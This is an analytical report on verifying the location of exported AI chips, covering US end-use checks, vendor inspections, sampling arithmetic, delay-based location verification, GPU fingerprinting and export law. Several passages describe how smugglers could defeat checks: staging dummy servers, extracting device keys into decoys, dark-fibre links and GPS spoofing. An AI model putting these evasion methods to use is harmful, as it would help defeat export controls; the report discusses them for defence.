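The most direct way to check whether a server is still at the data centre that bought it is to go and look. US officials do this in end-use checks, and Nvidia and the server makers also visit some customers. But there are few officials, and they need the host country's consent, while the companies often send people with an interest in making more sales.

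### Inspections by the US government

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Export control officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the checks. These figures cover every kind of product that BIS controls, and BIS gives no separate figure for AI chips.

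A bill reproduced on congress.wiki put the number of these officers at 11 in 2025, which works out to nearly 150 checks each, or about three a week. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, a single officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. BIS has been growing since then. In July, its head asked Congress to fund 65 enforcement officials overseas instead of 25, and 669 enforcement positions in total instead of 299 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The 25 may include officials who aren't export control officers.

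The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how a check works. An analyst picks a shipment, asks the exporter for the shipping papers and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer arranges the visit with the host government, looks at the goods and recommends a rating. The rating is "favourable" if the buyer is following the rules, "unfavourable" if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or had no office at its address.

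US officials have no right to enter a building in another country, so the host government can delay or prevent a visit. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy of tightening the rules for companies whose governments delay a check by more than 60 days. Its enforcement chief, David Peters, told Congress in February 2026 that he had not yet seen evidence of delays that long in China, according to *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*.

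The auditors found that analysts chose their targets inconsistently. One looked at shipments up to 12 months old and another at shipments up to five years old, by which time a diverted server would be long gone. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, 38 ended with an unfavourable rating and 94 with an unverified one. BIS cites this combined rate of almost 20 percent as evidence that the checks work. The rate suggests that analysts can pick suspicious shipments, but it doesn't show how many of the 544 favourable ratings were correct.

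A check also achieves little if nobody follows it up. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks in China and Hong Kong that BIS had approved over five years. It found 99 still open, including 23 that nobody had carried out, and BIS managers learned of this only from the auditors. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, analysts hadn't put the Chinese company on the watch list used to screen later licence applications. BIS accepted the recommendations but rejected the finding that it had done too little to enforce the controls, saying that end-use checks are only one part of that work.

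Both audits stress that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exports. In fiscal 2024 it approved 174 checks for nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one in 10,000. BIS responds, fairly, that most US exports, such as farm products, don't need a check. The percentage is especially uninformative for AI chips, which are concentrated in relatively few places. In November 2026 Malaysia had 55 approved data-centre projects in operation. Visiting each twice a year would take 110 visits, fewer than one officer's average in 2025, though a proper count of servers would take longer than a typical check. Smugglers may also keep chips in a warehouse that isn't on any list of data centres.

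### Inspections by Nvidia and the server makers

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to accept in-person inspections. GZERO Media reports that the companies often leave these to local salespeople at Nvidia and Super Micro, who may lose a customer if they report missing servers. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on its global trade compliance team. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged a group that included an Nvidia employee with smuggling servers to China.

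The Super Micro case reportedly led Nvidia to tighten its checks (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). But better inspections won't help if a suspect customer can keep buying, and Nvidia's no-sell list works only if server makers and distributors apply it too. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes an on-site check of Megaspeed by US and Singaporean officials in June 2025, the month Nvidia put the company on the list. Shipping records cited by the New York Times show more than $800 million worth of equipment with Nvidia chips going to Megaspeed over roughly the next eight months.

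### How to make a visit harder to fake

Advance notice gives an operator time to stage the site, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did with dummy servers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) raises this objection to a bill that would accept "periodic" audits, and argues that visits should be random or at very short notice. Host governments may not want American officials arriving unannounced. As a compromise, a government could approve a list of sites for the year, and inspectors could name one of them the day before a visit. A day is too short to borrow many servers, because some of these machines are the size of a refrigerator and weigh several thousand pounds. Sellers could put a similar right of access in their contracts.

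Announced visits are useful for reconciling records, because the operator can have the paperwork ready and the right technicians present. Inspectors can then use unannounced visits to check whether the agreed records are accurate.

Since smugglers can move labels, inspectors should also switch on the servers they choose, run a demanding program, and have each GPU with a device key sign a fresh challenge over a network connection the inspectors control. They can then compare the key with the one on record.

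Inspectors may also find equipment that is still boxed. In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia because of suspicions about how much it was buying. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, the Americans worried that Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes might go elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected, without firm proof, that some chips had already gone to China. But boxed servers may just be waiting for space or electricity. An inspector can open a random selection, connect them to power and test them. The inspector can then seal the rest, set a date by which the operator must install them, and return to check that it has.

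The inspector should have no stake in the sale, such as a commission on sales to the customer, and should not be chosen by the operator or the local sales office. If the seller pays an outside firm, the seller's compliance department could hire the firm and send a copy of each report directly to BIS, so that a sales manager can't suppress a bad result.

### How many servers to check

At a large site, inspectors can check a random sample of servers. They should draw the sample from the server maker's list of serial numbers for units delivered to the site, then ask the operator to produce those units. A sample drawn from the machines on the floor wouldn't reveal missing servers, because it could only include servers that are still there.

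Inspectors can check a random sample of servers, using the same arithmetic as for a batch of parts. If 2 percent of the listed servers are missing, 149 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing server, because the chance of finding none is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9 percent. If each check takes five minutes, two inspectors can finish in a little over six hours.

The number grows quickly when fewer servers are missing. The table assumes a site with 2,107 servers, a realistic size based on an inspection involving that many, which EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions.

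| Share missing | Checks needed at a very large site | Missing servers out of 2,107 | Checks needed at that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 105 | 58 |
| 2% | 149 | 42 | 144 |
| 1% | 299 | 21 | 279 |
| About 0.5% | 598 | 10 | 545 |
| About 0.1% | 2,995 | 2 | 1,636 |

At a very large site, the number of servers inspectors need to check is roughly 3 divided by the share missing, so halving that share doubles the work. To look for two missing servers, inspectors would have to check more than three-quarters of the servers at this site. That is hardly worthwhile for 16 chips, but 42 missing servers would be worth nearly $12 million at the price in Lui's order.

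The calculation fails if the operator chooses the sample. If it picks which 149 servers to show, the other 1,958 could be in China. If the servers were instead chosen at random, checking two would have a 99.5 percent chance of exposing such a fraud. An operator can also influence the sample less openly, for instance by declaring some rooms off limits to protect its customers' secrets. Inspectors should therefore count any chosen server they can't see as unverified, and not replace it with one that is easier to reach.

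Inspectors also have to recognise when a server is missing, even if a dummy has taken its place. If they mistake half of the dummies for real machines, they need about 300 checks instead of 150 to have the same chance of detecting a 2 percent loss. But a missing server isn't proof of diversion. If 0.5 percent of the servers are away for repair, a sample of 149 has about an even chance of including at least one of them. The operator should be able to produce the repair record, and the inspector should be able to confirm it with the repair company.

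### Evidence from outside the data centre

Inspectors can gather some evidence without access to the chips. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, names the buyer in the Super Micro case as the Bangkok company OBON. Officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed for its $2.5 billion of servers. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a site of that size would have been hard to miss.

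Nvidia rejected the criticism. A spokesperson said that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was an opportunity for America, not a red flag, and that start-ups can use servers to secure financing and data-centre space. A company may order servers before its building is ready, but that explains a mismatch only temporarily. The seller can deliver in stages, sending each new batch once the buyer has shown that the last one is running.

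Inspectors can check whether a site has enough space and electricity for the servers that should be there. If four servers fit in a rack, 2,107 servers need more than 500 racks, which an inspector can compare with the floor plan. At about 10 kilowatts each, the servers also need about 21 megawatts, plus more for cooling. If the site's supply is only 5 megawatts, most of them can't be running there. A sufficient supply doesn't prove that they are, because other equipment may be using it. Electricity records are too crude to reveal small losses. Removing 42 servers would cut demand by about 0.4 megawatts, which normal changes in workload could easily hide.

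Malaysia plans to collect this kind of evidence. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. They will also have to pay for capacity they reserve but don't use, which would make it expensive to reserve 100 megawatts for a mostly empty building. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware's objection that it is "virtually impossible" to count AI chips from power use alone. The minister hadn't said whether operators would have to list models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit.

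The disclosure will cover only GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The government expects to introduce its data-centre bill in 2027. An analyst quoted in the article warned that operators who rent out space may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power.

Officials could compare US export filings, which show what companies sent to Malaysia, with Malaysian customs records, which show what arrived and what left again. This could reveal shipments that never arrived or that soon moved on. Malaysia can't yet do this well. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and that he asked the United States for a list of buyers. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks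 US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* describes plans to search customs declarations and shipping manifests for GPUs that left the country. This search would miss servers that a smuggler had declared as ordinary computer parts, unless officials also compared the imports with what the data centres say they have.

A repair request can reveal where a server is, but owners of smuggled servers have little reason to contact Nvidia. In Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*, Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips. A lack of requests may be more revealing. A site with 2,107 servers has nearly 17,000 GPUs, so even a 1 percent annual failure rate would mean about 170 repairs or replacements a year.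 If the site reports none, the seller should ask who is maintaining the machines, or whether they are running at all.

Financial records can reveal chips where American inspectors could never visit freely. In *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, Zhao, Wee and colleagues used corporate filings, many of them registered with China's central bank, to find nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at three Chinese companies. The companies had ties to Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The filings are good evidence that the servers reached China, but they don't establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

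### What to borrow from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its methods include material accounts, seals and some inspections at short notice, all of which could work for AI chips.

The accounts start with what a site held at the last inspection, add what it received and subtract what it sent away or destroyed. A data centre that had 2,000 servers, received 300, scrapped 50 and moved 20 to another site should have 2,230. If inspectors can find only 2,200, the operator has to explain the missing 30. This accounting is easier for chips than for nuclear material, because servers can be counted and each has its own serial number, while nuclear material is often a powder or liquid that nobody can measure exactly.

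A seal lets an inspector avoid repeating a check, because if it is intact, the container's contents should be the same as on the last visit. Seals would suit boxed servers and spare parts, provided that they break when removed, unlike the stickers in the Super Micro case. They would be less practical for servers in use, because technicians have to open them for repairs.

Chip inspections differ from IAEA inspections in their legal authority. Countries accept IAEA inspections by treaty, whereas BIS enforces American law at foreign companies that may not have broken any local law. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari initially said he couldn't see what law Malaysia would use to investigate Megaspeed's subsidiary if it had bought GPUs for its own data centres. Malaysian agencies were nevertheless looking into the subsidiary later that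 month.

Nuclear inspectors also have better physical evidence of past activity. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and find particles of nuclear material long after someone has moved the rest. A diverted server leaves only an empty space, which the operator can fill with another machine.

Chip inspectors can tolerate larger losses than nuclear inspectors can. The IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark for the amount needed to make a bomb, so even a small loss matters. A few missing servers make little difference to a country's computing power, so a sample designed to detect a 2 percent loss may be enough.

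## Can a chip prove where it is?

An inspection shows where a server was on one day. Between inspections, a verifier can check the server's location over the network, using delay-based location verification. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly enough must be near the computer that sent it, whose location is known. A slow answer, however, doesn't prove that the chip is far away.

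### Timing a signed reply

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed using the method against smuggling. A later design document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, drew on interviews with seven professors and fills in more of the details:

1. **The verifier chooses a landmark.** This is a trusted server at a known place, preferably near where the chip is supposed to be.
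2. **The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number.** It starts a clock at the same moment.
3. **The chip signs the number with its device key.** Most GPUs can't run the exchange by themselves, so the server's ordinary processor passes the messages back and forth.
4. **The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives.** It checks the signature to confirm which chip answered.
5. **The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.** The chip must be somewhere inside a circle of that radius.
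6. **The landmark repeats the measurement.** It might do this 20 times and keep the shortest time. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

In ordinary attestation, an operator can forward the question to a chip somewhere else. Timing the reply helps expose this when the chip is in another country, because forwarding adds a delay, but the delay is too short to notice if the chip is across the road.

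The conversion from time to distance is simple. If the chip is *d* kilometres away, the signal has to cover at least 2*d* to get there and back. If it travels no faster than *v* and the round trip takes *T*, then 2*d* can't be more than *v* × *T*, so:

*d* ≤ *v* × *T* / 2

Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A reply after 5 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km of the landmark. A radio or laser link can be faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives a limit of 750 km.

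The chip also needs time to sign. If the verifier subtracts 10 milliseconds for signing, an operator who finds a way to sign in 5 can keep the chip 500 km of fibre farther away than it appears. Subtracting nothing is safest, but it makes the circle larger for everyone.

### A landmark in Singapore and a chip in Malaysia

Suppose a company says its chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. The table gives approximate straight-line distances and the shortest possible reply times.

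| Possible location | Distance from Singapore | Fastest round trip in fibre | Fastest round trip in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 315 km | 3.2 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Hainan, China's southernmost province | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |

If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, because a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds, whatever equipment the operator uses. A chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur can reply within that limit even if winding cables and busy routers add several milliseconds.

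The same reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because a 500 km circle around Singapore also covers Singapore and a large part of Sumatra. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur got a reply in one millisecond, the chip would be within 100 km of that city, assuming the signal travelled at fibre speed. That area contains only Malaysian territory and sea.

IAPS works through a similar case with real network times. A chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka, and the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way. Signals in fibre can travel 933 km in that time, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka and can't be in China. From Shanghai the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 4,848 km. That circle includes both Japan and much of China, so the chip's location remains unproved.

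The Tokyo result depends on the assumed signal speed, however. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal can travel 1,400 km in 4.665 milliseconds, just enough to reach Shanghai from Osaka. A verifier worried about exotic radio links would therefore need a landmark in Tokyo to clear the same chip.

### Why a smuggler can't remove the delay

An operator can easily slow a reply by holding it back or sending it on a detour, but this only enlarges the circle within which the chip could be. Delaying the reply of a chip in Shenzhen from 30 milliseconds to 60 does not help the operator show that the chip is in Malaysia.

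Making a reply faster is harder. An operator can rent dark fibre, which is unused cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimated that a private line between Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia, about 100 km apart, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Even a private line can't carry a signal faster than light travels in glass, so it doesn't defeat a verifier who uses that speed as the limit.

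A direct private line can defeat a verifier who uses a less cautious rule. The later design document proposes measuring the delays between landmarks and drawing a curve above about 95 percent of the results. Suppose this shows that signals in a region usually advance only 100 km per millisecond. The verifier would then read a 5-millisecond round trip as a distance of up to 250 km instead of 500, which clears more honest chips. But a smuggler with a direct private line could keep a chip nearly 500 km away and get the same time.

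Methods that estimate the chip's most likely position are also easier to fool, because an operator can delay the replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which this moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. For export controls, verifiers need to know only whether the chip could be in China, and they can determine that from the maximum distance without estimating the most likely position.

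All of this assumes that no one has tampered with the landmark. Someone who takes over a landmark can make it report a false time. In another experiment that IAPS cites, controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks therefore need good security, and placing them where a hostile government could seize them is risky.

### Slow networks and nearby borders

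Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. In that time, a signal at fibre speed could travel 35,600 km and back. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so the measurement cannot rule out any location on Earth.

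Honest owners on slow networks would have the same trouble. IAPS tried out real network times and thought that the strict vacuum limit might leave more than half of honest chips without proof of location, a very high rate for a system meant to pick out suspicious ones. More landmarks would reduce the rate, particularly if they connect directly to the networks that data centres use.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that a smuggler who slows down the replies would produce a suspiciously large area where the chip could be, which could alert regulators. This is true if the site's replies used to be fast, but at a new site, a large area could just as well mean a bad connection.

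The method is good at separating Malaysia from China because they are far apart, but much worse at separating neighbours. Round-trip times to two data centres 30 km apart on either side of the border between Hong Kong and Shenzhen differ by at most 0.3 milliseconds at fibre speed, and ordinary network traffic can easily cause a larger variation. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so this border matters little to BIS. This weakness would matter more for Gdansk and Kaliningrad, where a round trip between the cities could take as little as one millisecond. A chip in Gdansk could still prove its location to a landmark in the same city, but only over a fast local connection.

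### Satellites and internet addresses

Satellite positioning is far more precise, with an error of about 3 metres in good conditions. But the signals are too weak to reach chips reliably inside data centres, which are full of metal. They are also easy to fake because ordinary GPS has no encryption. IAPS describes one group of researchers who built a device that fakes the signals for about $200, and another who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change.

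Europe's Galileo satellites send signals that a receiver can authenticate. The later design document suggests using them at data centres near borders, where location estimates from network delays aren't precise enough. The owner would have to install an antenna, and the verifier would have to make sure the antenna was in the same building as the chips.

Internet addresses are easier to collect than delay measurements but are weaker evidence of location. Public databases list the country of most addresses, but an operator in Shenzhen can route its traffic through a rented server in Malaysia and appear under a Malaysian address. The detour slows replies, so it doesn't help the operator pass a location check based on delay.

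### Tests on real GPUs

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* reports that a small team of data-centre security experts demonstrated the exchange on an existing chip, the H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a verifier may not have to build its own. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call this prototype rudimentary.

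The most detailed measurements come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs from cloud companies and checked the advertised locations without help from the companies or Nvidia. Two of the tests used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices at known locations.

| Test | Landmarks that gave a result | Outcome | False locations rejected |
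|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in Sofia, early method | 30 | Smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km | 9 of 10 |
| Nvidia B200 | 169 | Within 44 km of the advertised site | 11 of 11 |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the advertised site | 11 of 11 |

In the Sofia test, the false location that passed was Reykjavik. (The study gives the score as nine out of 11, but one of those 11 places is Sofia itself.) The B200 result was much better mainly because a landmark was nearby. The reply took 0.79 milliseconds, so the chip was at most 79 km from the landmark. The V100's nearest useful landmark could only place it within 298 km.

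One of the 169 devices in the B200 test reported an impossibly short time, probably because its owner had registered it in the wrong place. The researchers' software discarded the measurement because it was inconsistent with the other 168. A system with only two or three landmarks would have had more trouble identifying the wrong one.

These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Nobody was trying to cheat, and the false locations in the published list were mostly on other continents. The researchers also relied solely on the cloud companies for the true locations.

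A more serious problem is that the network test timed a reply from the rented machine, not from its GPU. Alpay and Alpay identify the GPU separately, by measuring tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach its memory. They argue that this prevents an operator from using a decoy machine, but a machine in Malaysia could answer the network test while forwarding the GPU test to a chip in Shenzhen. To rule this out, the verifier would have to time the GPU's own answer.

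Larger studies of ordinary computers give a better idea of typical accuracy. The later design document cites one that was accurate to within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and another that achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median error of about 60 miles for the method. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At any of these accuracies, the method could tell Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour.

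### Identifying a chip without its key

If someone extracts a chip's device key, they can put the key in a cheap decoy in Malaysia and run the real chip in China. The decoy will answer quickly with a valid signature. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead.

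Their software makes the parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. As with other physical unclonable functions, the result varies from chip to chip. The verifier sends a new number each time, which changes the race, so the manufacturer would have to record each chip's results for many numbers before selling it.

Tee and Happel tried this on 24 rented H200s, with two different numbers and ten runs of each. Comparing a single new run with the recorded ones identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and using the better of two runs identified it every time. That is good for an early experiment, but at a site with 17,000 GPUs, a 1.2 percent error rate would cause about 200 mistakes if each GPU were tested once. The rate might also be higher when the software must choose among millions of chips instead of 24. Nobody yet knows whether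 the fingerprints stay the same over years of use.

The method is also slow, which makes it hard to measure distance by timing the response. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for a signal to travel through 290,000 km of fibre and back. If the running time varied by 1 percent, or if an operator could speed up the chip by that much, the distance estimate would be uncertain by 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Fingerprints may therefore be more useful for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than for measuring its distance.

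### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia has its own system for checking locations, as part of its Fleet Intelligence service. The software monitors each server, including each GPU's power use, temperature, speed, workload, memory and errors, and the server's processor, disks and network (Nvidia, 2026). It can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the source code so that customers can check what the software sends.

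The data go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains that customers view the data on a dashboard open to the teams their administrator has enabled. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. Nvidia also collects anonymous information about faults from all users to help predict failures.

The guide describes location as a label. A new server appears as "Unassigned" until the customer assigns it to a "compute zone", such as a data centre or a country. The guide doesn't describe any measurement that would check this label, so an auditor who relied on it would be taking the customer's word. Customers can also download the inventory as a spreadsheet, which is easy to edit, so an auditor should get the list directly from Nvidia.

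Nvidia has also developed a way to measure its chips' location. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had privately demonstrated it as an optional software update that uses the chips' confidential computing features. Avellar and Grunewald add that Nvidia confirmed it was measuring the delay in communication with its own servers, starting with Blackwell chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says Fleet Intelligence uses both delays and data from the servers to assess where chips are.

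When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it was optional, and the company said its GPUs contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The requirement of 30 November 2026 made the service mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and didn't list the chips it covers.

The service already includes more than 100,000 GPUs, but these would fill only about six sites with 2,107 servers each. They may also be the wrong ones to watch, since companies that joined voluntarily are less likely to be smugglers. The new requirement should reach more of the companies that worry investigators. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the tool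 if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. This suggests access to new chips may be a stronger incentive than a penalty.

The known smuggling cases in the United States involved many H100s and H200s. These are Hopper-generation chips, whose identity Fleet Intelligence can't check.

### When a chip doesn't answer

AI chips don't need the internet to work. An operator can disconnect them, block the landmarks' messages or never install the software. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method also can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, which is when many diversions happen.

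Delay-based verification is therefore a poor way to search for smuggled chips, but it can let honest owners prove that their chips are in place, so that inspectors can concentrate on the rest. Suppose sellers have delivered 10,000 GPUs to sites in Malaysia, and the owners prove that 9,500 of them are not in China. Inspectors then have only 500 to ask about. As with inspections, this works only if there is a list of the chips that should be at each site.

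Daily location checks would have been useful in the case of the 2,400 H100s that spent some weeks in a rented Malaysian data centre before going to China. All of the chips would have stopped responding at about the same time. That warning would probably have come too late to stop the shipment, but it could have prevented the next sale to the same buyer.

A chip can also fail to answer for innocent reasons, such as a broken cable, a new firewall or a repair. The later design document recommends repeating the measurement over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious. Comparing results across the whole site also helps. Chips in the same building usually share a connection, so if all 17,000 are slow, the network is a likely cause. If 16,900 answer quickly and 100 don't answer, the operator should be able to explain what happened to those 100.

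Someone has to act if there is no good explanation, because a smuggler can ignore the messages indefinitely if there is no deadline and no consequence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay measurements as the first check and following up with a live video tour or a visit. A seller could also hold back further deliveries until the buyer accounts for the missing chips.

Another option is for the chip to slow down or stop working if it can't prove its location. This would penalize smugglers who ignore the location check, even if no inspector can reach them. But if half of the chips that are where they should be can't pass the strictest version of the test, as IAPS feared, it would slow or disable those chips too.

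Some owners may not want to reveal even a rough location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the chip measures its distance from a landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area. This would need more trustworthy hardware than today's, because the verifier would have to rely on the chip's own calculation.

### Is it feasible?

Chip companies have questioned whether location verification is ready for wide use. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the technology lobby group TechNet wrote to Congress about the Chip Security Act, which would require such verification. According to Transformer, they called the bill's tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full review of technical feasibility first. Hoefer (2025) also argued, in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, that the proposal was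 not yet viable.

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, disagreed. He told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's position was closer to his than the industry letter suggests. AI Frontiers reported that month that the company had acknowledged it could develop a system to transmit limited data, including a chip's location.

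The two sides also disagreed about how much work was needed. Critics said that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, while the bill allowed 180 days. But the H100 already has a device key and the hardware to sign messages with it. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would need only a firmware update. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the work could take as little as six months.

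Cost isn't a strong objection either, although the estimates have risen. In 2024 IAPS expected a few dozen landmarks to be enough and put the total cost at less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald now estimate up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Spread over a million chips, even $12.5 million a year is only $12.50 per chip.

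Nvidia has since built the feature and is making it compulsory for some customers, so Foster was right that the basic technology was feasible. The industry's request for a review was still reasonable, because none of the published tests measures how well the method resists cheating, or how many chips it would fail to clear even though they are where their owners say they are. Both would be fairly easy to measure. Nvidia could run the checks for a month at data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia where inspectors had already counted the chips, and pay an outside team to try to fool the checks.

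## What does the law require, and should it require more?

US law regulates in detail who may receive an AI chip, but exporters have no general duty to check that the chip stays where they sent it. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would create one.

### An exporter's duties in December 2026

Exporters must follow the BIS rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which directed BIS to issue it. Whether a chip like the H100 needs a licence depends first on the destination and the buyer's parent company. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also describes how BIS will treat licence applications.

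| Destination or buyer | Is a licence necessary? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, or a company with its ultimate parent there | Yes | It normally refuses, but considers some less powerful chips for China case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the user or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | Case by case |
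| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has preapproved everyone involved | It normally approves |
| Other countries in BIS's groups D:1 and D:4 | Yes | It normally approves |
| Most other countries | Only if the buyer has a Chinese parent, for example, or the data centre serves Chinese companies on a large scale | Depends on the reason for the licence |

The exporter must also check the buyer against the Entity List. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the list on 23 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, but the listing also binds the server makers and distributors that had not stopped.

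According to National Law Review, exporters must file a monthly report to use the exception for American companies. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product and its performance, the quantity, and the date. It doesn't have to include serial numbers, so an inspector who finds 500 servers at the site can check the total but can't tell from the report whether they are the ones that were exported.

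The exception also depends on where a company has its headquarters, and a headquarters is easy to set up on paper. Hao Global, which admitted smuggling, was a Texas company with almost no assets. A similar company could set up a Malaysian subsidiary and claim the exception. The monthly report would at least give BIS the name of an unknown company that was suddenly buying a lot of chips.

Some chips can also be sold to China legally. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips there if the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and an American laboratory has tested the product. By 11 May, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. If these sales resume, finding an H200 in Shenzhen will no longer be good evidence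 of smuggling. Investigators would need its serial number to tell whether it was licensed.

In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal exports worth $126 million. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allowed BIS to charge.

### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

The new data-centre control applies to chips anywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The limit applies to the combined access of all companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

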